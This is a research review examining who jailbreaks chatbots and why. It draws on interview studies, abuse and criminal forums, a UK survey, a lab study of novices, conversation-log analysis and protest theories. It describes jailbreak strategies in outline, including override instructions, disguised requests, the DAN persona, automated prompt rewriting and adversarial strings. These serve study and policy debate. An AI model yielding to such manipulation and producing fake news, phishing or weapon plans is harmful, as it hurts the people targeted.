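Albert's third reason is hard to dispute as a prediction, since jailbreaks did get a lot of attention. One reader of the interviewee's blog post saw that attention as the problem, and complained that the interviewee was making jailbreaks "like a new passion" by publicizing them. No other participant reported being criticized for posting jailbreaks, and this one reported it only once. That suggests the circle approved of openness, but people outside it who disapproved may never have read the posts.

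### The case for telling the company first

Heather Frase, a Georgetown University researcher who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, told Freethink that jailbreakers should report a find to the company and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the company did nothing, they could publish to warn people. Security researchers call this approach *responsible disclosure*. Posting at once might let criminals use the jailbreak before the company could respond.

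Reporting a jailbreak to a developer helps only if someone there reads the report. Albert said that he and Vaibhav Kumar, a fellow student, sent their jailbreaks to OpenAI and posted them only after weeks without a reply. Shen and colleagues, who had more standing, reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted their paper, only one of the developers, LMSYS, had acknowledged the report.

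If a company doesn't reply, Frase's procedure lets the jailbreaker publish after a reasonable wait. It is less clear what to do if the company replies but has no fix, as one interviewee believed was the case with prompt injection.

A jailbreak may also work on more than one company's models. The best prompts that Shen and colleagues tested were written for ChatGPT but also worked on models from Google and others. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that security researchers at Mindgard got Grok to produce such images with a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT, and took the find to a reporter. Someone who tells only one company about a jailbreak may leave the others exposed, especially if that company then announces its fix.

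Inie and colleagues used "responsible disclosure" as one of the labels for their interviews, so the subject came up, but they don't say what participants told them about it or how often hobbyists report their finds.

### The case for keeping quiet

The Discord users who asked others not to spread their prompts wanted to avoid detection, presumably so that the prompts would keep working. People who sell jailbreaks or use them for abuse have the same reason to keep them secret. But secrecy can also be responsible when a jailbreak produces something dangerous and nobody can fix it, because publishing the prompt would mainly give it to more people.

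Frase argues that jailbreaking without sharing doesn't help anyone, because the weakness is still there for the next person to find, and that person may be less scrupulous. Keeping a jailbreak secret also offers less protection than it seems to, because the company can still see it on its own computers.

There is a little evidence that obscure prompts can keep working for longer. On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, three of the 129 prompts from smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time, and two of these came from Discord. The best prompt from the large clusters worked 48% of the time. Three prompts are too few to show that obscurity was the reason.

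The right choice depends largely on what the jailbreak does. If it only makes the furniture shop's bot write limericks about cats, it hardly matters whether the customer posts the trick, reports it or keeps it to herself. If it produces weapon instructions, Frase's procedure is much safer than immediate publication. A flaw that no company can fix is a good reason to warn the public, but the warning needn't include a working prompt.

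### Reddit bans the largest forum

When Shen and colleagues collected their data, the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members. It had more than 229,000 by December 2025, when Reddit banned it, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. Users said Reddit gave no warning.

Reddit replaced the forum with a notice saying only that the forum had broken Rule 8. In an older copy of Reddit's content policy, this rule forbids breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. The rule seems an odd fit, since the members were trying to break chatbots, not Reddit. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that the prompts might have interfered with Reddit's deals to supply data to companies such as OpenAI, but gives no evidence.

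At about the same time, the social network X changed its terms to prohibit jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls. The new terms took effect on 15 January 2026 and let X close the accounts of people who broke this rule. PiunikaWeb wrote that this looked like a coordinated effort by the big platforms, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that. X had its own motive, because its terms also covered what people typed into AI systems on its service.

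PiunikaWeb reported that many of the displaced Reddit users went to Discord and that some moved their prompts to decentralized platforms, which no single company controls. One forum named ChatGPTJailbreak runs on Lemmy, software that lets people host their own Reddit-like communities. urlert, a service that checks websites for threats, rated its traffic as low, so it evidently hasn't replaced the Reddit community of 229,000. The shared name isn't proof that former members of that community set it up.

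The ban probably made jailbreaks harder for casual users to come across, which may have prevented some misuse. It also moved discussion to places that outsiders can't easily read. Shen and colleagues could get the Reddit forum's posts from a public archive, but they needed an invite link for each Discord server.

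## Forums where sharing serves abuse or profit

Inie and colleagues made teamwork one of the defining traits of jailbreaking, but people who help one another can also be cooperating to abuse someone else. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied communities on 4chan and Reddit that deal in synthetic non-consensual intimate images, which are fake sexual images of real people who haven't agreed to them. Members answer beginners' questions, write guides and thank each other.

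Members discuss jailbroken general-purpose models, among other resources. Much of their other activity isn't jailbreaking, and the researchers didn't count jailbreakers separately. The study is good evidence of how an abusive AI community works, but it can't show what share of jailbreakers belong to one.

### What the researchers collected

Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from 4chan, a message board where posts are anonymous by default, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content. Both sets cover the 165 days from 9 June to 21 November 2025. The 4chan comments come from a single running discussion, which members restarted about five times a day as each thread filled up. The researchers read only the text, so they know what people said and offered to share but not what the images showed.

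Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The sample deliberately included many comments that mentioned tools or guides. The researchers used the labels to train a program that sorted the remaining comments by role and action. A simpler keyword search picked out resources and signs of particular harm, such as references to minors.

The program scored 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions, where 1 is perfect, on 200 comments it hadn't been given before. Most of its errors were missed labels, so the researchers treat their counts as minimums. This is reasonable for totals, but missed labels can push a percentage up or down.

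### Makers, educators and promoters

The study distinguishes six roles.

| Role | What a person in this role does |
|---|---|
| Maker (the study's word is "genner") | Shares images and answers requests for them |
| Educator | Shares tools and guides, and answers requests for them |
| Socializer | Chats, reposts and reacts |
| Requester | Asks for images or for help |
| Promoter | Advertises commercial products |
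| Veteran | Discusses the community and its history, or posts under a username |

Each label applies to a single comment, so the same person could be a requester in one comment and an educator in another. About 29% of the 4chan comments were labeled maker and 1.3% educator.

Members of 4chan mostly made images themselves and shared the means of making them. On Reddit, the researchers mainly found people promoting "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Of the 17,386 Reddit users in the sample, 1,543 mentioned at least one of these apps, and about two-thirds of those also posted a referral link. Some apps gave users free credits for bringing in customers. The 4chan members were less enthusiastic about commercial products, and 30% of their reactions to links to such products were negative.

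Part of this contrast comes from the method. The program trained on 4chan comments didn't work well on Reddit's longer and more varied posts, so the researchers searched Reddit only for the names of commercial apps, a method that finds promoters but misses most educators. Still, the specialized model that 4chan members mentioned most came up 1,049 times on 4chan and only 18 times on Reddit, which suggests that the two groups did have different interests.

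### A trade spread across several sites

Other people sell jailbreaks. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes research by Open Measures, a company that monitors online platforms. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the company's report, told IT Brew that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into an ecosystem with "its own division of labor". People discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging app Telegram. They advertise on X and reach the other sites through it, though Aliapoulios said this part was more his interpretation than a finding from data.

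The picture is plausible, but the article offers little evidence for it. Its only example of a Telegram seller is someone offering stolen company data, and that story came from an executive at a different security firm. Even if the sites do divide the labor this way, people who trade ideas on Discord may not know what somebody else later sells on Telegram. IT Brew describes the Discord stage as "collaborative R&D", which would fit hobbyists just as well.

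Open Measures also gains commercially if fringe sites look dangerous. Its *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* calls Telegram a primary marketplace for cybercriminals and advises security teams to monitor it and five other sites, which they can do with the company's own product. However, the company has more practice at watching fringe sites than most academics. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports jailbreak activity on forums, code-sharing sites and Telegram between July 2025 and July 2026. This offers some support, but Bitsight is also in the threat-intelligence business.

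The evidence that jailbroken models reach criminals is more concrete. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two tools that the security firm Cato Networks found on a crime forum. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on a Mistral model, and criminals used them to write phishing emails and malicious code.

SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a five-tier chatbot service marketed to criminals. Researchers at ThreatDown found signs of Grok in both the service's code and the chatbot's own answers, contradicting the seller's claim that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (that is, that it didn't secretly pass requests to another company's model). The code is the better evidence, since chatbots can be wrong about what they are.

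The customers of such a service, like the iPhone owners who downloaded a finished tool, don't need to know how to jailbreak anything. These customers, however, want to steal from people.

### What earns status

Hobbyists can win credit with a clever or funny find. In the 4chan discussion, comments that taught others, by sharing a resource or answering a request, were the most likely to get a response. About 66% of them drew at least one reply, compared with 57% of comments that shared images and 42% of those that made requests.

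Replies are a rough measure of status, because people reply to complain or advertise as well as to express admiration. On Reddit, nearly half of the replies to the ten most-answered referral posts linked to commercial apps. The people who posted these links were using busy threads to find customers.

Most of the 4chan educators also posted anonymously, so they couldn't build a lasting reputation. More than 95% of all comments were anonymous, as were 90% of those by educators. Some educators presumably just like being useful, as many hobbyists do. On Reddit, the free credits are a simpler explanation for teaching there.

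### How newcomers learn

The hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed picked up ideas from group chats and other people's screenshots. The 4chan community was better organized. Members linked to the same guides whenever they started a new thread, and experienced users helped beginners who got stuck.

Beginners had a good reason to learn, because few people would make an image for them. The researchers counted only 62 successful requests for an image out of 17,702. The true number is probably higher, since the program often failed to recognize a comment's purpose, but most requests evidently failed.

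To see how people became makers, Medeiros and colleagues followed the 391 members who used names. Of these, 172 posted images, and 71 of them had started in another role. Forty of the 71 (56%) had interacted with an educator before becoming makers. The researchers conclude that educators help turn onlookers into makers, and recommend disrupting educators to reduce abuse.

Educators very likely have this effect, but the 56% doesn't show how large it is. Active members talk to many people, including educators, and the study doesn't report how many members who never made an image had also talked to an educator. The researchers suggest that 56% may be a lower bound because some makers had learned before the study began. But those makers could just as easily have learned alone, and including them would then lower the figure.

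The community moved its teaching to another 4chan board in November 2025, and 4chan closed its Adult Requests board the following May. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* (2026) found members of the site's Technology board circulating dozens of guides to AI image tools that summer. The guides read like ordinary technical help and rarely mentioned sexual images of real people, but they regularly drew replies from users who wanted to make such images.

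### Whether finds become public

Hobbyists disagree about whether to post their finds, and some hide a prompt to keep it working. Neither hiding a prompt nor failing to report it to the developer proves bad intent. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that even researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

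The abusive 4chan community shared much of its material in public, where anyone could read the guides. Some veterans moved material they considered more extreme to private groups, citing a May 2025 US law that made it a crime to distribute such images online. Other members doubted that the law would affect them, and one pointed out that people were still posting celebrity fakes every day.

Sellers have the most to hide. The criminal chatbot's seller misled even customers about where its answers came from, perhaps because customers who knew might have tried to bypass the seller. By contrast, one interviewee worried about getting credit for other people's jailbreaks.

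People's reasons for secrecy reveal more than whether they share openly. A hobbyist who hides a prompt from OpenAI wants to keep using it, while someone who moves to a private group to avoid prosecution knows that others consider the activity a crime.

### Who gets hurt

The four points of comparison differ most sharply here. Unlike the furniture shop bot's limerick about a cat, which harms nobody, a fake sexual image always has a victim. The image is itself abuse, so it harms her even if she never meets a criminal or follows dangerous instructions.

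The targets are usually women. The 4chan guides led to files for making images of 141 famous women, and the researchers found none for men. Most requests with an identifiable target were for celebrities, but 1,259 comments were about targeting private individuals. When one member asked how to make images of people they knew, another pointed to the guide and claimed to have used it on every girl they knew.

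The keyword search also flagged 4,153 comments that referred to minors. Not all of these were about actual children, but the researchers reported the discussion to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Only one of the 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned a nudification app also mentioned consent.

Making an image of a classmate on request requires a victim, unlike publishing a prompt as a joke, although a swindler may later misuse that prompt.

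### Can jailbreaking still be called non-malicious?

People share, teach and thank one another in forums that serve abuse or profit, as they do in hobbyist communities. Jailbreakers' generosity to each other therefore doesn't show that their community is harmless or that they mean well towards everyone else.

Some jailbreakers build products for criminals, so the description isn't true of jailbreakers at large, though it may still be true of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed.

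None of these studies measures how much the two groups overlap. The overlap could be tiny, since many people who enjoy tricking a chatbot into swearing would be disgusted by the 4chan discussion, but it could also be large in places both groups use, such as Discord.

Anonymity makes the question almost impossible to answer on 4chan, but on Reddit, researchers could check how many of the 17,386 accounts in the sample had also posted in hobbyist jailbreaking forums. Medeiros and colleagues keep their full data private so that abusers can't use it as a directory, but they will share it with academic researchers on request. The check would miss anyone who used a separate account for each interest, as people who make these images have good reason to do.

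Prompts can also spread between the groups even if no members do. Shen and colleagues tracked jailbreaks across sites by comparing their text. A similar comparison with the hidden instructions in criminal chatbots could show how much of what the sellers offer came from hobbyists.

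## Ordinary users: a national survey and a laboratory study

The people in the interviews and forums had sought out jailbreaking, and some had become known for it. Finding out whether other people share their motives and skills requires studying ordinary chatbot users. Grosse and Ebert asked a large sample of British users what they had done. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave 92 people the same jailbreaking task and watched them attempt it. Other researchers compared jailbreak attempts with normal chat in more than two million real conversations.

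### Asking about jailbreaking without using the word

Grosse and Ebert posted their results in October 2025 but collected the answers in June and July 2024. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in research. Of the 3,270 UK adults they screened, 1,166 (36%) used a chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of these completed the main questionnaire. They excluded 137 of them for failing a check question, rushing or saying that they didn't use chatbots after all, which left 906.

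The questions about refusals didn't use the word "jailbreak". They gave the example of a chatbot that says it isn't allowed to answer, and only people who had met a refusal went on to the question about trying to get around it. The researchers rewrote the questions after an earlier wording confused all three volunteers who tested it. Four new people tested the revised version and had only minor comments.

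Neutral wording probably made people more willing to admit to jailbreaking, but it also covers a great deal. The customer who coaxed a limerick out of the furniture shop's bot would count. So would somebody who rephrased an innocent question because the chatbot had misunderstood it, as one respondent had done. ("I was doing nothing wrong," this person wrote.)

### How many people had tried

| | Never | Once | Several times |
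|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot had refused them something | 483 | 186 | 165 |
| They had tried to get it anyway | 107 | 114 | 117 |

In all, 231 people had tried to get past a refusal. Grosse and Ebert give the share as about 25% in some places and 28% in others because they use two denominators. The 25% figure uses the full sample of 906, which treats the 72 people missing from the table as if they had never tried. The 28% figure leaves them out and uses the 834 people counted in the table's top row. Sampling error adds about three percentage points of uncertainty in each direction, so "about a quarter" is a fair summary.

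Most of the people who hadn't jailbroken a chatbot had never had one refuse a request. Only 351 people had met a refusal, and about two-thirds of them had tried to get around it. The overall share of people who jailbreak therefore depends heavily on how often chatbots refuse, and it would fall if developers made them refuse less, even if nobody's attitude changed.

About half of the 231 had tried only once. The other 117 chose the questionnaire's only other positive answer, "Yes, frequently", which Grosse and Ebert report as "several times". Neither answer fit somebody who had tried twice, so the 117 probably include people who had done it two or three times as well as enthusiasts.

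Weekly users made up 36% of the adults screened, so roughly one UK adult in ten both used a chatbot every week and had tried to jailbreak one. Less frequent users who had tried it would add to this number. The number has probably grown since 2024, because more people now use chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), the share of American adults who use them rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026. But new users may be less inclined to experiment, and today's models refuse different things, so the survey can't give a current figure.

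### Three reasons, almost equally common

People could choose more than one reason for trying. Slightly more than half of the 231 chose each of these: exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries (129 people), fun or entertainment (121), and getting information they wanted (120).

Curiosity and fun are therefore common motives among ordinary users too, but these users wanted the refused information about as often as they wanted to play.

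Many people had mixed motives. Grosse and Ebert report that 191 people gave one reason, 65 gave two and 38 gave all three, but these figures add up to 294, more than the number of people who had jailbroken anything. The 191 seems to include the 65 people who gave two reasons. The totals are consistent if 126 people gave only one of the listed reasons and two gave only some other reason.

The near tie between the reasons is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questionnaire offered only these three and "Other". Just two people wrote in something else. Someone who persisted because the refusal annoyed them, or because they wanted a funny screenshot to post, would probably have chosen the closest option. "Desired information" is also broad enough to cover a plot detail for a novel, the safe dose of a medicine or instructions for a weapon.

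Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behavior. They suggest that people looking for information may just be frustrated with a chatbot that works badly, and that developers could sometimes offer an experimental mode with looser limits instead of defending every refusal. This seems sensible for limericks and gory fiction. But they also warn that innocent curiosity can do damage at work, for example if an employee plays with a company chatbot that has access to payroll data.

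### Men, women and a puzzling regression

Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (168 of 520 men, or 32%, compared with 60 of 380 women, or 16%). The gap is far too large to be due to chance. It suggests that the shortage of women among the 28 interviewees wasn't entirely due to recruitment, although the imbalance there was greater.

Women and men may also jailbreak for different reasons. Of the 60 women who had jailbroken a chatbot, 21 (35%) did it for entertainment, compared with nearly 60% of the men. Grosse and Ebert found no significant difference between men and women when they compared all the reasons together. Still, a study that interviews mostly men could easily overstate how often people jailbreak for entertainment.

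People who rated themselves as better with chatbots were also more likely to have tried to jailbreak one, as were people who had started using chatbots very recently or a long time ago. Age made no significant difference after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

Yet none of these characteristics predicted jailbreaking when Grosse and Ebert put them into a regression, a calculation that estimates each one's effect while holding the others constant. The regression as a whole was not significant either (p = 0.3).

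The researchers' main explanation is that the characteristics overlapped. People who rated their technology skills highly tended to rate their chatbot skills highly too, with a correlation of 0.6. When two characteristics tend to occur together, a regression can't easily separate their effects, so its estimate of each is less certain. If men also rated their skills more highly, the effects of gender and skill would be hard to separate too.

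Overlap probably isn't the full explanation. With two predictors whose correlation is *r*, it multiplies the standard error of each estimate by

1 / √(1 − *r*²).

A correlation of 0.6 gives a factor of 1.25, which makes the estimates 25% less precise. That wouldn't normally hide a two-to-one difference among 900 people. Overlap between characteristics also makes it hard to tell which one matters, but it shouldn't make them all look irrelevant when taken together.

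Another possibility is that men met more refusals than women but reacted to them in much the same way. Men in the survey were more likely to use chatbots out of curiosity or for entertainment, which may have led to more refusals. The regression included only people who had met a refusal, since nobody else answered the question about trying, so gender would then matter in the full sample but not in the regression. Comparing men and women on each question separately would settle this. The raw counts are good evidence that more men jailbreak, but they don't show why.

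### Ninety-two people and one task

Yu and colleagues tested directly whether ordinary users are good at jailbreaking, which the survey can't show. Their study won a distinguished paper award at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference.

The researchers recruited 50 men and 42 women through social media and word of mouth. Nearly two-thirds were between 18 and 25, and nobody was over 45. All had used ChatGPT. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers made sure that half were "novices" (1 to 5) and half "experts" (6 to 10). Half of each group could ask ChatGPT to help them devise prompts, and the rest worked without it.

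Participants had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story with as much detail as possible. The researchers based the task on a case in China, where police had arrested a man for allegedly using ChatGPT to spread fake news. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, but they couldn't communicate with one another. Each received a $15 gift card.

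Trained annotators scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. Expertise clearly helped, but some novices did well without it. Experts were more likely to get at least one score of 2 or 3 and generally had higher total scores, while some novices got only refusals. The researchers' conclusion that people often succeeded "regardless of their expertise" is therefore slightly too strong.

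Help from ChatGPT made no significant difference to people's best scores. With only 46 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

### What people did after a refusal

Most novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly for the fake news story. Only 11 of the 46 experts did, presumably because the others knew it would fail. All of these requests failed. Twenty-one novices then made a small change, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and this failed too.

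Novices who got further had changed their approach entirely, for instance by disguising the purpose of the request. They came up with several well-known strategies without having seen any examples. Their prompts were more varied than the experts', perhaps because they had fewer existing jailbreaks in mind. One kind of disguise was new to the researchers, who had already sorted 448 jailbreaks from the internet into types. Everyone who used this disguise got at least one detailed answer.

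The experts relied much more on other people's work. Forty-one of them imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree and often reused the same keywords and character names. Their advantage may have come as much from having read jailbreaks as from any special feel for the model.

In a survey after the task, participants suggested two more strategies and explained why each should work. The researchers tried both in a limited test and found them less effective than the participants' prompts. This is a small but useful check on the intuition that the interviewees valued highly.

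A third of the participants (33) were astonished that people could manipulate a model that seemed secure, and eight said they trusted it less. Hacc-Man's designers hoped that jailbreaking would make people more aware of risks, and these responses lend that some support, although nobody asked the participants about their trust beforehand.

### Was it skill or persistence?

Yu and colleagues can't fully separate skill from persistence. People chose when to stop, so the experts may have scored higher partly because they kept going. Each extra attempt could raise a person's best score or total, but couldn't lower either. The share of attempts that succeeded would have been a better measure of skill.

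The failed attempts provide more evidence about persistence. The researchers gave 766 of them, more than eight per participant, to an automated system. One language model rewrote each prompt and another rated how harmful the reply was, repeating this for up to 100 rounds. The system turned 729 (95%) into successes. The remaining 37 were all short, simple prompts from the stage when people asked directly.

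So even a failed prompt was usually a workable starting point for a person or program that kept revising it. The researchers had built the system around three types of change that their earlier tests suggested would work, so it combined some expert knowledge with repeated attempts, unlike the earlier calculation, which assumed a hundred identical tries.

The task was also fairly easy. When the researchers tried existing jailbreaks on different kinds of request, the model avoided an outright refusal 31% to 40% of the time for misinformation, depending on the type of jailbreak, but only 4% to 16% of the time for explicit content. GPT-3.5 was an easy target too, and GPT-4 already resisted the same jailbreaks much better. A novice who could get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5 might have failed with a harder request or a newer model.

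Newer models are still far from secure. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tested four popular chatbots in May and got detailed plans for deadly attacks in less than half a day. Because the testers were government investigators, this doesn't show what a novice could do.

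### Are jailbreaks more complicated than normal chat?

If novices can write jailbreaks, the ones people write outside the laboratory may not be very sophisticated either. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* investigates this using 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Most came from general users, and the rest mainly from ShareGPT and two red-teaming events at the DEF CON conference.

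The researchers divided the conversations into successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful jailbreaks and normal chat. They then sampled about 104,000 of them and compared the users' messages on 12 measures, including length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, how much the text could be compressed, and how predictable it was to a small language model.

They used *Cliff's delta* to measure the size of each difference. Delta is the chance that a random message from the first group scores higher than a random message from the second, minus the chance that it scores lower. It is 0 if neither group tends to score higher, and 1 if the first group always does.

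Of the 36 comparisons, 33 gave a delta between −0.15 and 0.15, which the researchers treat as negligible. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20, meaning that, ignoring ties, a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. The jailbreak messages also had a slightly less varied vocabulary and were slightly more repetitive, but longer texts tend to reuse more words, so the difference in length may explain both. Yu and colleagues likewise found that longer jailbreaks were a little more successful, with a correlation of about 0.2.

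Users' messages also did not become more complex over time in the one large collection with suitable dates. The chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023, after OpenAI updated its models, and mostly stayed that way. The researchers conclude that jailbreakers are "stuck" at a level of complexity set by the limits of human ingenuity, while safeguards continue to improve.

### A rude conversation is not a jailbreak

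This conclusion depends on a very loose definition of a jailbreak. A program scored each message for toxicity, roughly how abusive or obscene it was. If both the user and the chatbot wrote something toxic, the researchers counted a successful jailbreak. If only the user did, they counted an unsuccessful one. They classed everything else as normal.

Under this rule, a user who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return counts as having jailbroken it, but one who politely coaxes it into explaining how to make a bomb may not. The furniture shop's customer doesn't count either. The researchers chose this definition because intent is indeed hard to measure in a large collection, but toxicity is a poor substitute for intent.

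Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, found that two popular toxicity detectors missed most jailbreaks. They labelled 10,166 opening messages to Vicuna, an open chatbot, using software and human judgment, and classed 1.75% as jailbreaks. In tests on part of this collection, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.5% of the jailbreaks, and Perspective flagged 1.2%.

OpenAI's tool also supplied the toxicity scores for the largest of the six collections in the complexity analysis. Most of the real jailbreaks in that collection may therefore be in the "normal" group, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. The researchers scored most of the other conversations with a detector called Detoxify, which Lin and colleagues didn't test.

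*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the second-largest collection, gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats. When the researchers ran both detectors on the users' messages, Detoxify flagged 8.1% and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Nearly nine in ten of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual, so a good part of the complexity analysis may actually be comparing sexual chat with other chat.

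Even with a perfect definition, we couldn't judge from a text's complexity how hard it was to discover. A plain sentence that works might be somebody's two-hundredth attempt, while anyone can paste in a long, elaborate prompt. The analysis is reasonable evidence that toxic conversations look much like others on these measures, but weak evidence of a limit on human ingenuity.

The 1.75% that Lin and colleagues found is compatible with the survey's figure of about a quarter, because Lin and colleagues counted messages and Grosse and Ebert counted people. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year and tries one jailbreak counts as a jailbreaker in the survey, but hardly affects the share of jailbreaks in a chat log.

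### How much skill, persistence and community matter

The laboratory study's results with novices are the best evidence that a person can jailbreak a chatbot without much skill. The survey also supports this, since the quarter of regular users who reported trying can't all be specialists, but it doesn't show how many succeeded. The complexity analysis supports it only weakly because of the definition it uses. All of this evidence is about models from 2023 and 2024, and skill may matter more with models that resist a novice's first dozen ideas.

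People can also jailbreak models without a community. The laboratory participants couldn't consult anyone, and novices still invented strategies that whole forums had been devoted to. But a community lets people copy jailbreaks instead of inventing them. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in their collection were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times. Users at 531 internet addresses tried DAN, the unrestricted character from Reddit, 2,337 times, although it got a toxic reply only 16% of the time, while the best of the seven got one 71% of the time. Even among the experts in the laboratory, nearly all borrowed from jailbreaks they had seen.

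Persistence may be the main difference between enthusiasts and ordinary users. Ordinary users share the enthusiasts' curiosity and sense of fun, and most people who meet a refusal will try to get past it. But half of those in the survey had done so only once, whereas many of the interviewees would spend an afternoon on a single attack and then look for another. Grosse and Ebert didn't ask how long people kept trying before they succeeded or gave up, though the next survey could easily include that question.

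## Jailbreaking as protest, and the objection that it rehearses coercion

Grosse and Ebert didn't list protest among the reasons British users could choose for getting around a refusal, and neither of the two people who wrote in their own reason mentioned it. Some scholars nonetheless interpret jailbreaking as political, whether as resistance to AI companies, a way to regain creative control from algorithms, or peacebuilding. They base these interpretations mostly on prompts and screenshots, so it isn't clear that jailbreakers would agree.

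A few jailbreakers talk about jailbreaking as protest. Many of the 28 interviewees worried about harm, and one wanted people to see that OpenAI didn't have its models under control. Alex Albert, who ran Jailbreak Chat, wanted to expose the values that companies had built into their models, and the founder of one jailbreaking server opposes filters. But when Inie and colleagues sorted their 265 labels, they left "censorship" uncategorized instead of putting it under motivation. They did put "control" under motivation, but didn't explain what it covered.

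### Using the rules against the rule-makers

In *Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's student at the University of Warwick argues that jailbreaking is *counter-conduct*. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the term in his 1978 lectures for resistance that works within a system of rules and turns it against itself. His examples included medieval mystics, who sought God without relying on a priest but remained Christians. People who practice counter-conduct want to be governed differently rather than to overthrow the whole system.

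Foucault thought that schools and barracks shaped people by watching them, judging them against a norm and keeping records. The student finds all three techniques in chatbots. Filters check what users type, human raters reward the answers that developers want, and companies keep logs. Users also adapt as they learn which requests get good answers.

A jailbreaker exploits the obedience that this training produces. The student's main example is DAN, the unrestricted character. The user orders the model to disobey, so the model breaks the company's rules by following the user's order. The student calls this "ironic obedience". The user also takes over the company's job of judging the model's answers.

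This describes well how such a jailbreak works but explains little about why anyone writes one. When the furniture shop's customer uses the bot's helpfulness to get a limerick about a cat, she too turns the system against its own rule. She may not object to the rule or even know about it. A follower of Foucault could reply that her motives don't matter, because counter-conduct describes how people resist, not what they believe. That's fair, but it means a jailbreak can be counter-conduct without being a protest.

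The student closely read about 500 prompts and policy documents but interviewed nobody. The prompts came from two public collections, and the policy documents included texts from OpenAI and Anthropic and the European Union's AI Act. The student filed the users' prompts under "User-Generated Counter-Conduct" when assembling the material, then gave every type of jailbreak the same label in the coding scheme, so the study could hardly have concluded that jailbreaks were anything else.

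One of its three cases is a string of near-gibberish that academic researchers, not hobbyists, generated with a program to test security. The string got several companies' models to comply with harmful requests. If it counts as resistance, then practically any attack on a chatbot does too.

Conflicting dates undermine another case that would otherwise be excellent evidence of counter-conduct. The student says that OpenAI began citing the AI Act in its safety documents in mid-2024, and that users responded by quoting legal and policy language to the models as if it gave them permission. But the student's source for these prompts is Shen and colleagues' collection, which ends in December 2023, so none of the prompts could be a response to a document from 2024. The student gives one sample phrase that cites the Act by its official number, but credits it to OpenAI and the Act, not to a user.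 Users may well have tried this, but the dissertation doesn't show that they did.

The student concludes that a jailbreak-proof model may be impossible, and that companies should let users help write the rules and challenge them. The second point doesn't follow from the first, because being unable to stop people from breaking rules isn't a reason to let them help write the rules. A better reason to consult users is that they know which refusals are unreasonable.

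The student also points out that every successful jailbreak shows the developer what to fix, so people who jailbreak in protest end up improving the system they oppose. They might find that discouraging, though a company could welcome it.

### What users say they want

Some users do object to safeguards in their own words. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romances with AI, found that users often complained after the limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play appeared to tighten. One user wondered whether the filter had become stricter, because they could no longer even kiss their AI girlfriend's neck. Several complained that they couldn't reach anyone at the company to ask about a deleted character or a new rule. Many posts asked for or recommended other platforms, often ones with looser rules. Changing apps is also a way to protest and takes less effort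 than jailbreaking.

Users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had similar grievances. According to *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), they complained that unclear rules blocked innocent videos. They treated the restrictions as puzzles and worked together to invent alternative words that would get past the filters. But they also criticized one another, for instance for making videos of real people against the app's guidelines. The researchers conclude that users want "consistency, explanation, and control, not anarchy".

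That is very close to wanting someone to govern them differently, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence in the Warwick prompts because these people were talking to each other rather than to a model. But neither study set out to sample jailbreakers, and a person can be furious about a filter without ever trying to get around it.

### Playing stupid on purpose

Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, sees jailbreaking as creative disobedience. He uses "artificial stupidity" to mean pretending not to know what a technology is for, to find a use its makers didn't intend. His examples include the artist Micheál O'Connell, who went through automatic supermarket checkouts without buying anything and got a receipt as proof, and Remigijus Audiejaitis, a photographer blind from birth, who said he was photographing sound.

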